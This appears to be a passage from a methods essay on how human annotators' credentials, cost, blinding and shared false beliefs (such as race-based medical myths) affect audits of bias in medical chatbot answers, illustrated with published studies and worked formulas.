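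Specialists sometimes grade answers more leniently than other clinicians do. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, a 2025 study of answers about inflammatory bowel disease by ChatGPT and by humans, specialists in the disease gave an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, while clinicians from outside the specialty gave 3.96. Perhaps the specialists recognized correct statements that the others doubted. Low scores from general clinicians therefore don't necessarily mean that a specialist would have found even more errors.

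### Credentials, recruitment and price

The studies in this section use "expert" for people with very different qualifications. The medical experts in *MedHalu* had a degree in health or medicine and earned $18 an hour. *Beyond Accuracy* (Roy, Khatua and colleagues, 2024) recruited 44 "medical experts" on Prolific at £13.20 an hour, and a graduate degree in biomedical science was enough to qualify. They were asked to explain why GPT-4 had chosen the wrong option on 300 medical exam questions. Although the form showed them the correct option, they labelled a substantial share of GPT-4's explanations as reasonable. Annotators who accept a wrong answer when shown the correct one are unlikely to catch the error without that help, though some exam questions may well have two defensible answers.

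Self-reported degrees and jobs may also be false. These studies don't show how often that happens, because the teams that relied on profile filters do not report checking certificates. Even a low rate of false answers could matter when few members hold the job in question. Suppose that 2% of a platform's members are doctors, and that 2% of the others tick the "doctor" box by mistake or to get better-paid work. Every 1,000 members would then include 20 real doctors and about 20 false ones, so about half of the people who pass the filter would not be doctors. The problem is smaller for broad categories such as "works in healthcare", because many more members really belong to them.

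Vetting experts takes time if researchers do it themselves. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) recruited five medical experts through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to fact-check health claims. The researchers received 117 proposals, gave 19 candidates a sample task, interviewed seven and hired five over four weeks. The sample task tested whether candidates could follow instructions and explain their judgments, which a licence doesn't guarantee. The experts charged $22 to $35 an hour and spent about 20 minutes on each claim.

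Researchers can recruit verified clinicians more easily through Prolific, which advertises more than 1,200 healthcare studies in the past year. Fact-checkers cost Cecil and Freedman $30 an hour, more than the $14 that Levy and colleagues paid but less than the $130 for verified clinicians.

The total cost depends as much on the time spent on each answer as on the hourly rate. The table gives the cost of having three people label each of 500 answers, or 1,500 labels, at three speeds. Agarwal and colleagues allowed two hours for 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes each. Roy and colleagues allowed 100 minutes for 20 long answers, or 5 minutes each. The 20-minute column assumes annotators look up evidence, as the freelancers on Upwork did.

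| Annotators | Hourly pay | 2.4 minutes (60 hours) | 5 minutes (125 hours) | 20 minutes (500 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened healthcare workers | $14 | $840 | $1,750 | $7,000 |
| People reporting a health degree | $18 | $1,080 | $2,250 | $9,000 |
| Tested fact-checkers | $30 | $1,800 | $3,750 | $15,000 |
| Verified clinicians | $130 | $7,800 | $16,250 | $65,000 |

These figures cover only pay. Roy and colleagues spent £1,467 on annotation, but 900 labels at their stated pay rate and speed would have cost about £990. The difference probably went on platform fees and a pilot.

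A fact-checker can spend twice as long on each answer as a verified clinician reading quickly from memory, for less than about half the cost. Given how much the first readers in MDHJudgments missed, the longer reading may be the better choice when the facts are easy to look up, but it is a worse choice when the answer depends on clinical experience, as with the lasting effects of a tick-borne infection.

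A team can also use clinicians only for disputed answers. For example, three screened healthcare workers could label each of the 500 answers, taking 5 minutes per label, and one verified clinician could then spend 5 minutes on each of the 200 most disputed. This would cost about $3,900, compared with $16,250 if clinicians did all the labeling. However, the clinician would never see an error that all three workers missed. In MDHJudgments, 389 of the 834 adjudicated sections reached the clinicians only because GPT-5 had flagged them.

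The distinction between "crowd" and "experts" is less clear than it was in 2022, when the comparison was between a nurse practitioner and Mechanical Turk workers. In MDHJudgments, the medical professionals who found 12% of the errors were employees or collaborators of the research team, and the clinicians whose verdicts served as the reference were paid by the task on a crowd platform. The doctors who graded answers in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) worked for the company that made two of the three models under test. A paper that reports "expert annotation" should state the experts' qualifications, who verified them, how long the experts spent on each answer and whether they had to look anything up.

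## What is gained and lost when researchers label the answers themselves?

Researchers who distrust the annotators they can hire can label the answers themselves, as Levy and colleagues did for age and location. They understand what the study is meant to measure and will label carefully. But they also know the study's expected result, and medical researchers have measured how that kind of knowledge affects judgment.

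### What researchers know that hired annotators may not

Some labels depend on facts outside medicine. Whether an answer about birth control is right for a 16-year-old in Idaho may depend on whether state law lets her get it without a parent's consent, and a doctor in Vermont has little reason to know Idaho law. A researcher can look it up, and the habit of looking things up may also explain why the AI researchers had higher recall in MDHJudgments.

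Researchers also know what their test is meant to measure, so they can notice when an item doesn't measure it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. He checked whether four chatbots admitted that something was missing, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. When he reread the 33 shortened conversations behind a sample of 50 answers, he found that 14 could still be answered. Seven asked for rewriting or administrative help, for which a good answer doesn't depend on expressing uncertainty. A hired annotator with a form to fill in would probably have graded those answers like the rest.

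Two researchers can also discuss hard cases. When Levy's pair came across an answer that gave the same success rate for condoms at every age, they could have agreed on a rule and rechecked the earlier answers. With crowd workers, changing a rule means paying for the labels again. But once two people have agreed on how to label an answer, their labels count as only one opinion, so a team should keep the labels from before the discussion and measure agreement on those.

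### What researchers expect and stand to gain

A researcher who suspects that a chatbot neglects older people will look hard for omissions in its answers to them. She may find real omissions that other readers miss, but she may also mark down an answer she would have accepted if the user were 25. If she knows which chatbot wrote the answer, her opinion of that chatbot can also affect her label.

A researcher who labels the answers herself may also have a stake in the result. An academic team can probably publish a clear finding of bias more easily than a finding of none. People who work for the model's maker, like the doctors in the study by Kocaman and colleagues, would probably prefer to find none. Afrasyab, a physician, was one of three annotators in his own study, and he founded the company that paid for it. He discloses both facts and reports no ties to the makers of the chatbots.

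Internal annotators are usually few and may resemble one another. They often have similar training, may be close in age, and have spent months discussing the same idea of what bias looks like. If nobody on the team is over 50, they may all miss that an answer about sex ignores menopause. This worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how similar the members of teams that label medical chatbots' answers are, or how much that similarity affects their labels.

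### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medical trials

There is much better evidence on what happens when people know which result to hope for. In many clinical trials, an outcome assessor has to judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's angina has improved. The assessor is blinded if they don't know which treatment the patient received.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes required a good deal of judgment. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

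The 36% refers to odds ratios. For example, suppose a trial has 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, and the blinded assessor counts 40 failures among the treated patients and 50 among the untreated. The odds of failure are 40 to 60 with treatment and 50 to 50 without, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. If the unblinded assessor judges just ten of the 200 patients differently, counting 30 failures among the treated instead of 40, the odds ratio falls to 0.43, which is 36% lower.

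The real numbers were similar. In the typical trial, changing the unblinded assessor's verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the exaggeration, even though the two assessors disagreed about 22% of patients, because most of their disagreements cancelled out. Unblinded assessors were more lenient with everybody, but they recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients and only 18% fewer among the others. This gap made the treatments look better.

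The same group then pooled 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, in which outcomes were scored on a scale (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*). The average benefit was 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how widely patients' scores spread) when blinded assessors did the scoring and 0.23 higher when unblinded assessors did, an exaggeration of 68%. The confidence interval for that percentage is very wide, from 14% to 230%.

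Some of the difference may have come from how the assessors examined patients. The largest exaggeration was in a trial of a wrinkle filler, where the unblinded assessors were the investigators who had given the treatment. They saw the patients in person, while the blinded assessors looked at photographs. In the six trials where both assessors used the same kind of examination, the exaggeration averaged only 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. Six trials are too few to show that the method of examination explains the rest, but the 68% probably shouldn't be attributed to knowledge of the treatment alone.

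A much larger study found no average effect of blinding assessors. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, a project known as MetaBLIND, drew on 142 meta-analyses covering 1,153 trials. They compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not, rather than comparing two assessors within one trial. In the 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the odds ratios without blinding were on average 1.01 times those with blinding (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and lower numbers mean the unblinded trials exaggerated the treatment's effect. Exaggeration was no greater for outcomes that needed more judgment.

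| Source | Comparison | Trials | Unblinded odds ratio divided by blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) | Two assessors in the same trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Trials without blinding differ from blinded ones in other ways, which could hide an effect of blinding. They may admit a wider range of patients and control treatment less strictly, so that the treatment actually works less well in them. The comparison also leaves out topics on which every trial blinds its assessors, and blinding may matter most there. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result, and they still recommend blinding until someone has repeated the study.

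Comparing two assessors in the same trial avoids most of these problems, but few trials have two, and those that do may be unusual. Later reviews of such trials found less exaggeration. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues estimated it at 29% across 66 trials. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three reviews covering 83 trials and estimated 14%, rating the certainty of the evidence as moderate. An average exaggeration of around 10% is within the intervals of both studies in the table. Blinding probably does affect subjective judgments, but 36% is too high to use as a general estimate.

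### From patients to chatbot answers

Labelling a chatbot's answer is like judging whether a wound has healed, because both require a yes or no where the line is unclear. But two annotators read exactly the same words, whereas one assessor may examine a face and another a photograph. That is a reason to expect a lack of blinding to have a smaller effect on text labels. However, a researcher who labels answers for her own study may care more about the result than an assessor hired for a trial. No study seems to have had blinded and unblinded annotators label the same chatbot answers, although the experiment would be inexpensive.

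The 3% figure gives a rough idea of which results are at risk. In Levy's study, GPT-3.5's gap between ages 25 and 70 was 32 answers, based on 212 labels, and 3% of those labels is about six. If the researchers' expectations had tipped six labels toward the hypothesis, the unbiased gap would be 26 answers, which is still large. But six such labels would account for most of a nine-answer gap, like the one between the sexes. In the worst of the medical trials, the share was 28% of patients, and an error that large could account for the whole age gap.

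A bias audit is also harder to blind than a trial, where an assessor can judge a wound without knowing how a doctor treated it. An annotator has to know that a question is about a 70-year-old to judge whether the answer suits one. A team can still hide which chatbot wrote the answer and whether the user had mentioned an age. It could also show each annotator only one age per answer, so that nobody judges the same answer for ages 25 and 70 side by side, though this takes far more reading.

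Blinding graders to which chatbot wrote an answer doesn't correct for a shared assumption. A grader who believes that people of 70 don't have sex will pass an answer that ignores them, whether or not she knows its source.

### Ways to make internal labels more trustworthy

The easiest precaution is to hide the model's name, as Zhang and colleagues did. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) also did this in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, which covers a rare disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. They put 20 questions to six chatbots, removed the chatbots' names from the 120 answers, put the answers in a common layout, and shuffled their order for each of three specialists, who worked separately.

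Removing a chatbot's name from an answer doesn't always hide which chatbot wrote it. In the study of the rare disease, answers from Qwen averaged 2,126 Chinese characters and answers from Claude 971, so a specialist who had used both might have guessed the source. Researchers can check for this by asking annotators at the end to guess. The three specialists also worked at the hospital that ran the study and had helped choose the 20 questions, so the same people decided what patients need to know and whether the answers provided it, though this gave no chatbot an obvious advantage.

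Medical researchers routinely blind the people who rate outcomes. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials, found that all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, although five did not describe how they maintained it.

A team should also settle its guidelines before labelling starts. It can try a draft on practice answers, discuss disagreements, revise the rules and leave those answers out of the results. Otherwise it may choose between two sensible rules after seeing which one gives the clearer finding. Such a choice can change the results considerably. Using Afrasyab's form on the same 50 answers, one independent clinician accepted 52% as dealing properly with the missing information, and another accepted 70%. He suggests that the first may have wanted chatbots to ask before advising, while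 the second was content with conditional advice. Both standards are defensible, and the form did not specify which to use.

The researcher decided late, in response to review, which conversations made a fair test. The study's main claim about grading is that model judges are more lenient than doctors. Over all 50 answers, the model judges' acceptance rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of the three human annotators by majority vote. On the 28 answers he considered a fair test, the difference was 29 points. A cleaner sample may well show a real effect more clearly, but he had an interest in the result when he selected this one. He published his selection, so somebody else can redo it.

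Outside annotators can show how much a finding depends on the researchers' own labels. The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study were unpaid volunteers with no ties to his company or the chatbots' makers, and none of the three annotators, including Afrasyab, could see which chatbot had written an answer. Afrasyab accepted 54% of the answers. On average, the four model judges were too lenient by about 22 points measured against his labels, about 24 against the stricter clinician's, and only about 6 against the more lenient clinician's. Because the stricter clinician's labels gave a similar result to his, Afrasyab's strictness need not have come from wanting a particular outcome. But one of the four judges was slightly stricter than the more lenient clinician, and using only Afrasyab's labels would have made the finding look more certain than it is.

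If outsiders are too expensive for the whole set, one of them can label a random part of it, and the team can then look at the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the outsider reads 100 answers and disagrees with the team on 20. If the team was stricter in 15 and more lenient in 5, the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. But a bias that affects only 3% of labels, like the one in the typical medical trial, wouldn't stand out from ordinary disagreements in a sample of 100. Detecting it would take about 1,000 answers. A small outside check can therefore detect a strong bias in the team's labels, but it can't show that a narrow gap between two groups is real.

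The outsider's labels should also stay separate from the team's. Afrasyab and the stricter clinician agreed on 47 of the 50 answers, so they formed the majority on those 47 whatever the third annotator thought. The majority accepted 54% of answers, the same share as Afrasyab did. He therefore treats the two clinicians' separate labels as the main reference, and he released each annotator's labels so that readers can leave his out.

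## What evidence is there that annotators hold the assumptions being tested?

An outside annotator can correct a research team's labels only if she doesn't share the team's mistaken beliefs. Levy and colleagues reported that their crowd workers overlooked pregnancy after 40, but published no figures. Figures do exist for beliefs about race, because psychologists studying why American doctors undertreat Black patients' pain asked people directly what they believed about Black and White bodies.

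### False beliefs among crowd workers and medical trainees

Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, showed people 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people, 11 of them false, and asked how true each one was on a six-point scale. The two samples were 92 Mechanical Turk workers and 222 medical students and residents (doctors still training in a specialty). The main analysis covered only White participants. The table gives the percentage who rated each of four false statements at least "possibly true".

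| False statement | Crowd workers (92) | First-year students (63) | Second-year students (72) | Third-year students (59) | Residents (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people have thicker skin | 58% | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Black people's blood clots faster | 39% | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| Black people age more slowly | 23% | 21% | 28% | 12% | 14% |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 20% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |

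About 73% of the crowd workers and 50% of the trainees accepted at least one of the eleven false statements. Rating a statement "possibly true" was enough to count as accepting it, and some people probably chose that rating because they had no idea. Even so, these ratings may matter for grading, because an annotator who thinks a claim is possibly true has little reason to mark an answer down for including it.

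The later-year students and the residents accepted fewer false statements, which may mean that training corrects some false beliefs. But Hoffman's team compared different people at each stage rather than following the same people over time. The 25% figure for residents represents only seven people, and the study included no experienced doctors.

The trainees also read two short cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one about a Black patient and the other about a White patient. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a painkiller. A narcotic counted as the right answer because most of the ten experienced physicians who had read the same cases would have prescribed one. Trainees who held more false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment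 for the Black patient. Trainees who held few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, but their treatment choices did not differ significantly between the two patients.

These effects are modest, and the treatment result falls just short of statistical significance under some of the alternative models that Hoffman and colleagues tried. The study also can't show that the beliefs caused the ratings, and a follow-up gives reason for caution about assuming they did. In *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, a 2019 working paper, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues looked at the 111 non-White trainees whom the main analysis had left out. These trainees accepted the false statements about as often as the White trainees did (42% against 34% for thicker skin), but their beliefs did not predict how they rated pain or chose treatment. The group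 was small enough to hide a weak link, though the difference in this link between White and non-White trainees was statistically significant.

A shared assumption distorts a study only if annotators act on it. The non-White trainees may not have used their beliefs when judging the patients, or may have corrected for them. So a questionnaire can show how common a false belief is among potential annotators without showing whose labels that belief would change.

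People can also act on an assumption that no list of false statements covers. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) reports experiments in which White and Black Americans, including registered nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain. It traces this assumption more to beliefs about status and hardship than to race itself. A screened healthcare worker could well be a nurse, and nothing in these results suggests that her profession or race would protect her from the assumption.

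### The same claims in chatbots' answers

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots on some of the same claims. Four physicians wrote nine questions based on Hoffman's list and on medical formulas that once adjusted for race. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times. The versions tested are now more than three years old. Two physicians checked all 180 answers for discredited claims about race, and only once needed a third to break a tie.

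All four models gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness, but none claimed that White people have larger brains. On pain, GPT-4 correctly denied a racial difference in all five runs, while Claude sometimes gave a biological explanation for one. The models' mistakes partly matched the trainees'. Trainees accepted the claim about thicker skin more often than any other false statement, and the claim about larger brains was among those they accepted least (no more than 2% in any year).

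Only a few of Hoffman's statements were among the nine questions, so the match could be a coincidence, but it also has a plausible explanation. Models learn from text people wrote, including old textbooks, and Omiye and colleagues suggest that later training with human feedback may have corrected the claims most widely known to be racist. If so, the remaining errors would tend to be ones the people giving feedback didn't recognize as errors. The companies didn't publish enough about their training for anyone to check this.

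*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) gave Hoffman's whole questionnaire to two models. To simulate each trainee, the researchers told the model the trainee's age, sex and year of training. Google's Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements and GPT-4 accepted 9%, compared with 12% for the trainees. Neither the models nor the trainees gave Black patients significantly lower pain ratings overall, but raters who accepted more false statements were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating. The researchers found no sign that this link differed between people and models, though the estimate is very imprecise. The models may also have imitated the mistakes a trainee of that description would make, and might not repeat them to a patient.

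Newer tests mostly look for other kinds of racial bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of racial or ethnic bias, only some of which found it. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, from 2026, tested whether models diagnosed patients of different races equally well. Of 108 comparisons for models that worked from text alone, four showed statistically significant differences, about one fewer than expected by chance. GPT-5 showed no significant differences. These results are encouraging, but a model that diagnoses everyone equally well can still repeat the false claim that Black skin is thicker when someone asks.

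### How physicians, equity experts and the public rated the same answers

Pfohl and colleagues had annotators grade answers that contained some of these errors. They collected 17,099 ratings from 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the public. The physicians worked in the United States, Britain or India and had 6 to 20 years' experience after their specialist training.

The main form asked whether an answer contained significant bias, minor bias or none. Annotators who reported bias then chose from six kinds:

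- information that is inaccurate for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring social causes of unequal health
- failing to challenge a prejudiced question
- withholding information or resources from some groups

The team also wrote or collected 4,619 questions likely to draw out such faults and published them as EquityMedQA. Some came from people who had studied the model's earlier failures, and many were variations that the team prompted Med-PaLM 2 to write. One of the questions is how to detect breast cancer in gay men.

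On the EquityMedQA questions, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and equity experts in 12.6%, which is not a meaningful difference. On a separate set of 240 questions, 140 of them ordinary and 100 from the most provocative part of EquityMedQA, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%.

Physicians reported more bias than equity experts did on ordinary health searches and on the questions that Med-PaLM 2 had written, so equity experts aren't simply better at noticing bias. Individual annotators may partly explain these results. One physician supplied 3,006 ratings and one equity expert 2,783, each roughly a third of their group's total. If either was unusually strict or lenient, that could have shifted the whole group's rate. The published margins of error, like those in Cecil and Freedman's study, don't account for such differences between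 individuals.

Later researchers can easily overlook who did the rating. *FairMedQA* (2025), a test of bias in medical question answering, reports that experts found 12.6% of the responses to EquityMedQA biased. That figure comes from nine equity experts who judged one model's answers, and the mixed set shows how much such a figure can change with the group of raters.

Members of the public reported more bias than either group of experts did. Each rated three answers from the mixed set, and the team compared their ratings by age, race and gender.

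| Who rated the mixed set | Ratings | Ratings that reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 713 | 8% |
| Health equity experts | 710 | 22% |
| Members of the public | 786 | 43% |
| – aged 18 to 24 | 120 | 68% |
| – aged 25 to 34 | 138 | 64% |
| – aged 35 to 44 | 132 | 43% |
| – aged 45 to 54 | 129 | 37% |
| – aged 55 to 64 | 129 | 24% |
| – aged 65 and over | 138 | 22% |

People under 25 reported bias three times as often as people aged 65 and over. The age groups differed most on whether an answer ignored social causes, used stereotypes or left people out. Black participants reported bias in 59% of their ratings and White participants in 37%. Age and gender explained some of that gap, but after adjustment for both, the odds that a Black participant would report bias were still about 1.8 times those for a White participant. This result is less certain than its margin of error suggests,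 because the study had only 33 Black participants and the analysis treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three people. Men and women did not differ significantly.

Without reference labels, nobody can tell from the table whether younger people, who reported bias most often, found more real faults or ticked "bias" more readily. Readier ticking probably explains a good deal of the gap, because members of the public who rated the same answer agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Whether a rating reported bias evidently depended much more on who was reading than on what the answer said. The physicians' low rate may be too low, and for a few answers there is independent evidence that it was.

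### Skin thickness and kidney formulas

Pfohl and colleagues also gave Med-PaLM 2 the nine questions from Omiye's study. One question produced the answer about skin thickness that only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged. The answer included the claims that both layers of the skin are thicker in Black people and that this may help to prevent wrinkles.

The older Med-PaLM had answered this question correctly, saying that skin color has nothing to do with skin thickness. Of the five equity experts who compared the two models' answers, two judged the newer, false answer less biased, one preferred the older answer, and two called it a tie. The newer answer may have appealed to the two who favored it because it ends by advising everyone, whatever their race, to protect themselves from the sun, which sounds inclusive.

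Most annotators also reported no bias in answers that recommended an outdated way to estimate kidney function. Doctors use a formula to estimate from a blood test how well the kidneys filter blood. Older formulas raised the result if the patient was Black, and researchers published formulas without race in 2021. Med-PaLM 2 gave an older version that multiplies the result by 1.21, so a Black patient whose result would otherwise be 55 gets 67. That puts her above 60, which the model described as the start of the normal range, and her kidney disease might then go unnoticed for longer.

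All 11 physicians had finished their training before 2021, so those who learned a race-adjusted formula would have learned it as good practice. A shared assumption is therefore a plausible explanation for kidney function, since the physicians and the model could both have been repeating what medicine taught until recently.

### Other reasons for a missed error

A missed error doesn't prove that the annotator believes it. Pfohl and colleagues don't report asking annotators about their own beliefs, and they suggest fatigue as a possible cause of missed errors. The typical physician rated 344 items and the typical equity expert 710. Both groups spent a median of just over a minute per item, and the quickest ratings took two or three seconds. Most adults would need close to a minute just to read the answer about skin thickness, which is about 225 words long, so an annotator working at the usual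 speed had hardly any time left to think about it or look anything up.

Haste is a weaker explanation for this answer than for most, though. Five of its 13 sentences state that Black skin is thicker, so anybody who read even half of it would have seen the claim.

The form may have contributed more. It asked about bias, and an annotator who knew the claim was false might have considered it a medical mistake rather than bias. The form's examples of bias did include inaccuracy for some groups, but this was one item in a long paragraph. An earlier draft let annotators answer that they were unsure, while the final version offered only significant bias, minor bias or no bias. An annotator who vaguely suspected that the claim was an old myth therefore had to mark the answer as either biased or unbiased.

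Omiye's study supports this explanation. Its physicians were looking for discredited claims about race, and they caught the skin-thickness claim in answers from all four models. The contrast suggests that people find this error much more easily when they know what to look for, although the answers came from different models and the physicians may have known the subject better.

Hoffman's figures allow a rough estimate of how much belief alone could explain the missing reports. About a third of the White trainees thought it at least possible that Black people have thicker skin. If a third of Pfohl's annotators believed this and everyone else reported the claim, a group of five would produce one report or none only about 5% of the time, yet both groups did. Either the belief was much more common among these professionals than among medical students, which seems unlikely for experts in health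 equity, or several of them doubted the claim and still didn't report it. Probably some annotators believed it and others missed it for other reasons, but the ratings can't show how many of each there were.

### Attitudes and what people notice

Researchers would have to measure both the beliefs and the labels of the same annotators to settle this question. No published study seems to have done this for chatbots' health answers, but studies in other fields have, and they found that annotators' beliefs correlated with their labels.

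Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, showed crowd workers from three countries sets of image search results, some of which were skewed by gender, and asked how objective the results were. Workers whose answers to a questionnaire showed more sexist attitudes were less likely to notice and report the gender bias. This is close to a bias audit, because the workers were judging a computer system's output and their own attitudes made a fault in it look normal.

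Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Annotators with Attitudes* when they asked people to rate how toxic social media posts were. In one of the paper's two experiments, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A shared assumption may therefore make annotators find fault with good answers as well as miss faults in bad ones. For example, someone who thinks of pregnancy as a matter for younger women might mark down a reply about contraception for spending a paragraph on women in their forties.

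Neither study shows that the attitudes caused the labels, and both concern judgments on which people openly disagree. Whether Black skin is thicker than white skin, by contrast, is a question of fact, and an annotator with no ill will can get it wrong because a lecturer taught them the wrong answer. Hoffman and colleagues similarly note that racist attitudes generally don't predict who underestimates Black patients' pain. A questionnaire about sexism or racism might therefore miss annotators who hold a false medical belief, and asking about the belief itself would be more likely to identify them.

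### What an annotator's age, sex or race can predict

Researchers record annotators' demographics more often than their beliefs, because age and sex are easy to ask about. But demographics are a poor guide to how any one person will label. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic content. Giving the models the annotators' demographic details did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

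Later work supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that annotators' demographic and similar details explained less than 10% of the variation in labels in existing datasets of subjective judgments. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained large language models on five labelling tasks. The models got better at predicting people's labels, but they did so mostly by learning the habits of particular annotators and learned little about how demographics relate to labels.

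These findings are compatible with the large gaps among the members of the public in Pfohl's study. They reported no bias in 57% of their 786 ratings, so always guessing "no bias" would be right that often. Guessing "bias" for Black participants and "no bias" for everyone else would raise that to only 59%, even though the two rates, 59% and 37%, look far apart. The gain is small because most participants were not Black, and Black participants often disagreed with one another. Age predicts the ratings better, but guessing "bias" for everyone under 35 and "no bias" for everyone else would still be right only 68% of the time.

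A team that recruits a balanced panel will therefore probably get a wider range of opinions, and perhaps a different overall rate of reported bias, but it can't assume that balancing the panel has removed a false belief. In Hoffman's study, non-White trainees were at least as likely as White trainees to think that Black people have thicker skin. Ten professionals read that claim in Med-PaLM 2's answer, and the two who objected came from different professions. Pfohl and colleagues had no information about the experts' age, sex or race that might have shown how else those two differed from the other eight.

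## How does a shared assumption change the bias a study measures?

If annotators hold the belief that an audit is testing for, the audit's estimate of bias can be too low, too high, or about right by chance. The result depends on whether the belief makes them accept flawed answers or reject correct ones, and on how much more often they do so for one group than another.

### A formula for the observed score

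Suppose annotators label a chatbot's answers for users of one age. Call the true share of correct answers p, the chance that annotators accept a correct answer a, and the chance that they accept a flawed one b. Perfect annotators would have a = 1 and b = 0. The share of answers that the study counts as correct is

observed share = pa + (1 − p)b

The first term is the correct answers that annotators accept, and the second is the flawed answers they accept. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers. In its example, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of flawed ones. The measured score is then too high when the true score is below 75%, and too low when it is above 75%.

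Annotators who make errors at the same rates for every group therefore make the groups look more alike. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (a − b). Suppose a chatbot's answers are correct 95% of the time for 25-year-olds and 70% of the time for 50-year-olds. With the error rates in that example, the study would report 87% and 72%, a gap of 15 points instead of 25. Simple inattention could shrink the gap further. If annotators accepted every correct answer but overlooked flaws as often as the first readers in MDHJudgments (79% of the time), the measured gap would be about 5 points.

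A shared assumption makes error rate a or b differ between the groups. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain that equal error rates in two groups bias a comparison towards no difference, while unequal ones can bias it in either direction.

### Bias hidden and bias exaggerated

Suppose a 50-year-old woman whose periods have become irregular asks whether she can stop using contraception, and the chatbot tells her that she can. Doctors generally advise carrying on until at least a year after the last period. An annotator who thinks of pregnancy as a matter for younger women may well accept the answer, though she would reject the same advice to a 25-year-old. If annotators accept every correct answer, but accept 10% of flawed answers for 25-year-olds and 60% of flawed answers for 50-year-olds, the observed shares are:

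- 25-year-olds: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 95.5%
- 50-year-olds: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 88%

The gap has shrunk from 25 points to 7.5. Missing 10% of flaws at both ages would have narrowed it by only 2.5 points, so the extra leniency towards answers for 50-year-olds accounts for the other 15. If annotators accepted 85% of the flawed answers for 50-year-olds, the gap would disappear. If they accepted more, the chatbot would seem to serve 50-year-olds better than young people.

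The same belief can also make annotators reject good answers. Suppose they think the topic doesn't concern 50-year-olds, so they reject 30% of the correct answers for that age. If they accept no flawed answers for either age, they would accept 95% of the answers for 25-year-olds and 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of those for 50-year-olds, a gap of 46 points.

Most of the answers here are correct, so wrongly rejecting answers can distort the score more than wrongly accepting them. For the 50-year-olds, rejecting a tenth of the correct answers lowers the score by 7 points, while accepting another tenth of the flawed ones raises it by 3.

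| Annotators | Score at 25 | Score at 50 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Accept 90% of correct and 30% of flawed answers at both ages | 87% | 72% | 15 points |
| Overlook flaws more often at 50 | 95.5% | 88% | 7.5 points |
| Reject correct answers at 50 | 95% | 49% | 46 points |
| Overlook flaws and reject correct answers at 50 | 95.5% | 67% | 28.5 points |

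The last row combines both mistakes, and its gap is nearly right even though 39% of the labels for 50-year-olds are wrong. A developer who used those labels to improve the chatbot would get poor results, since 21 of every 33 rejected answers were fine.

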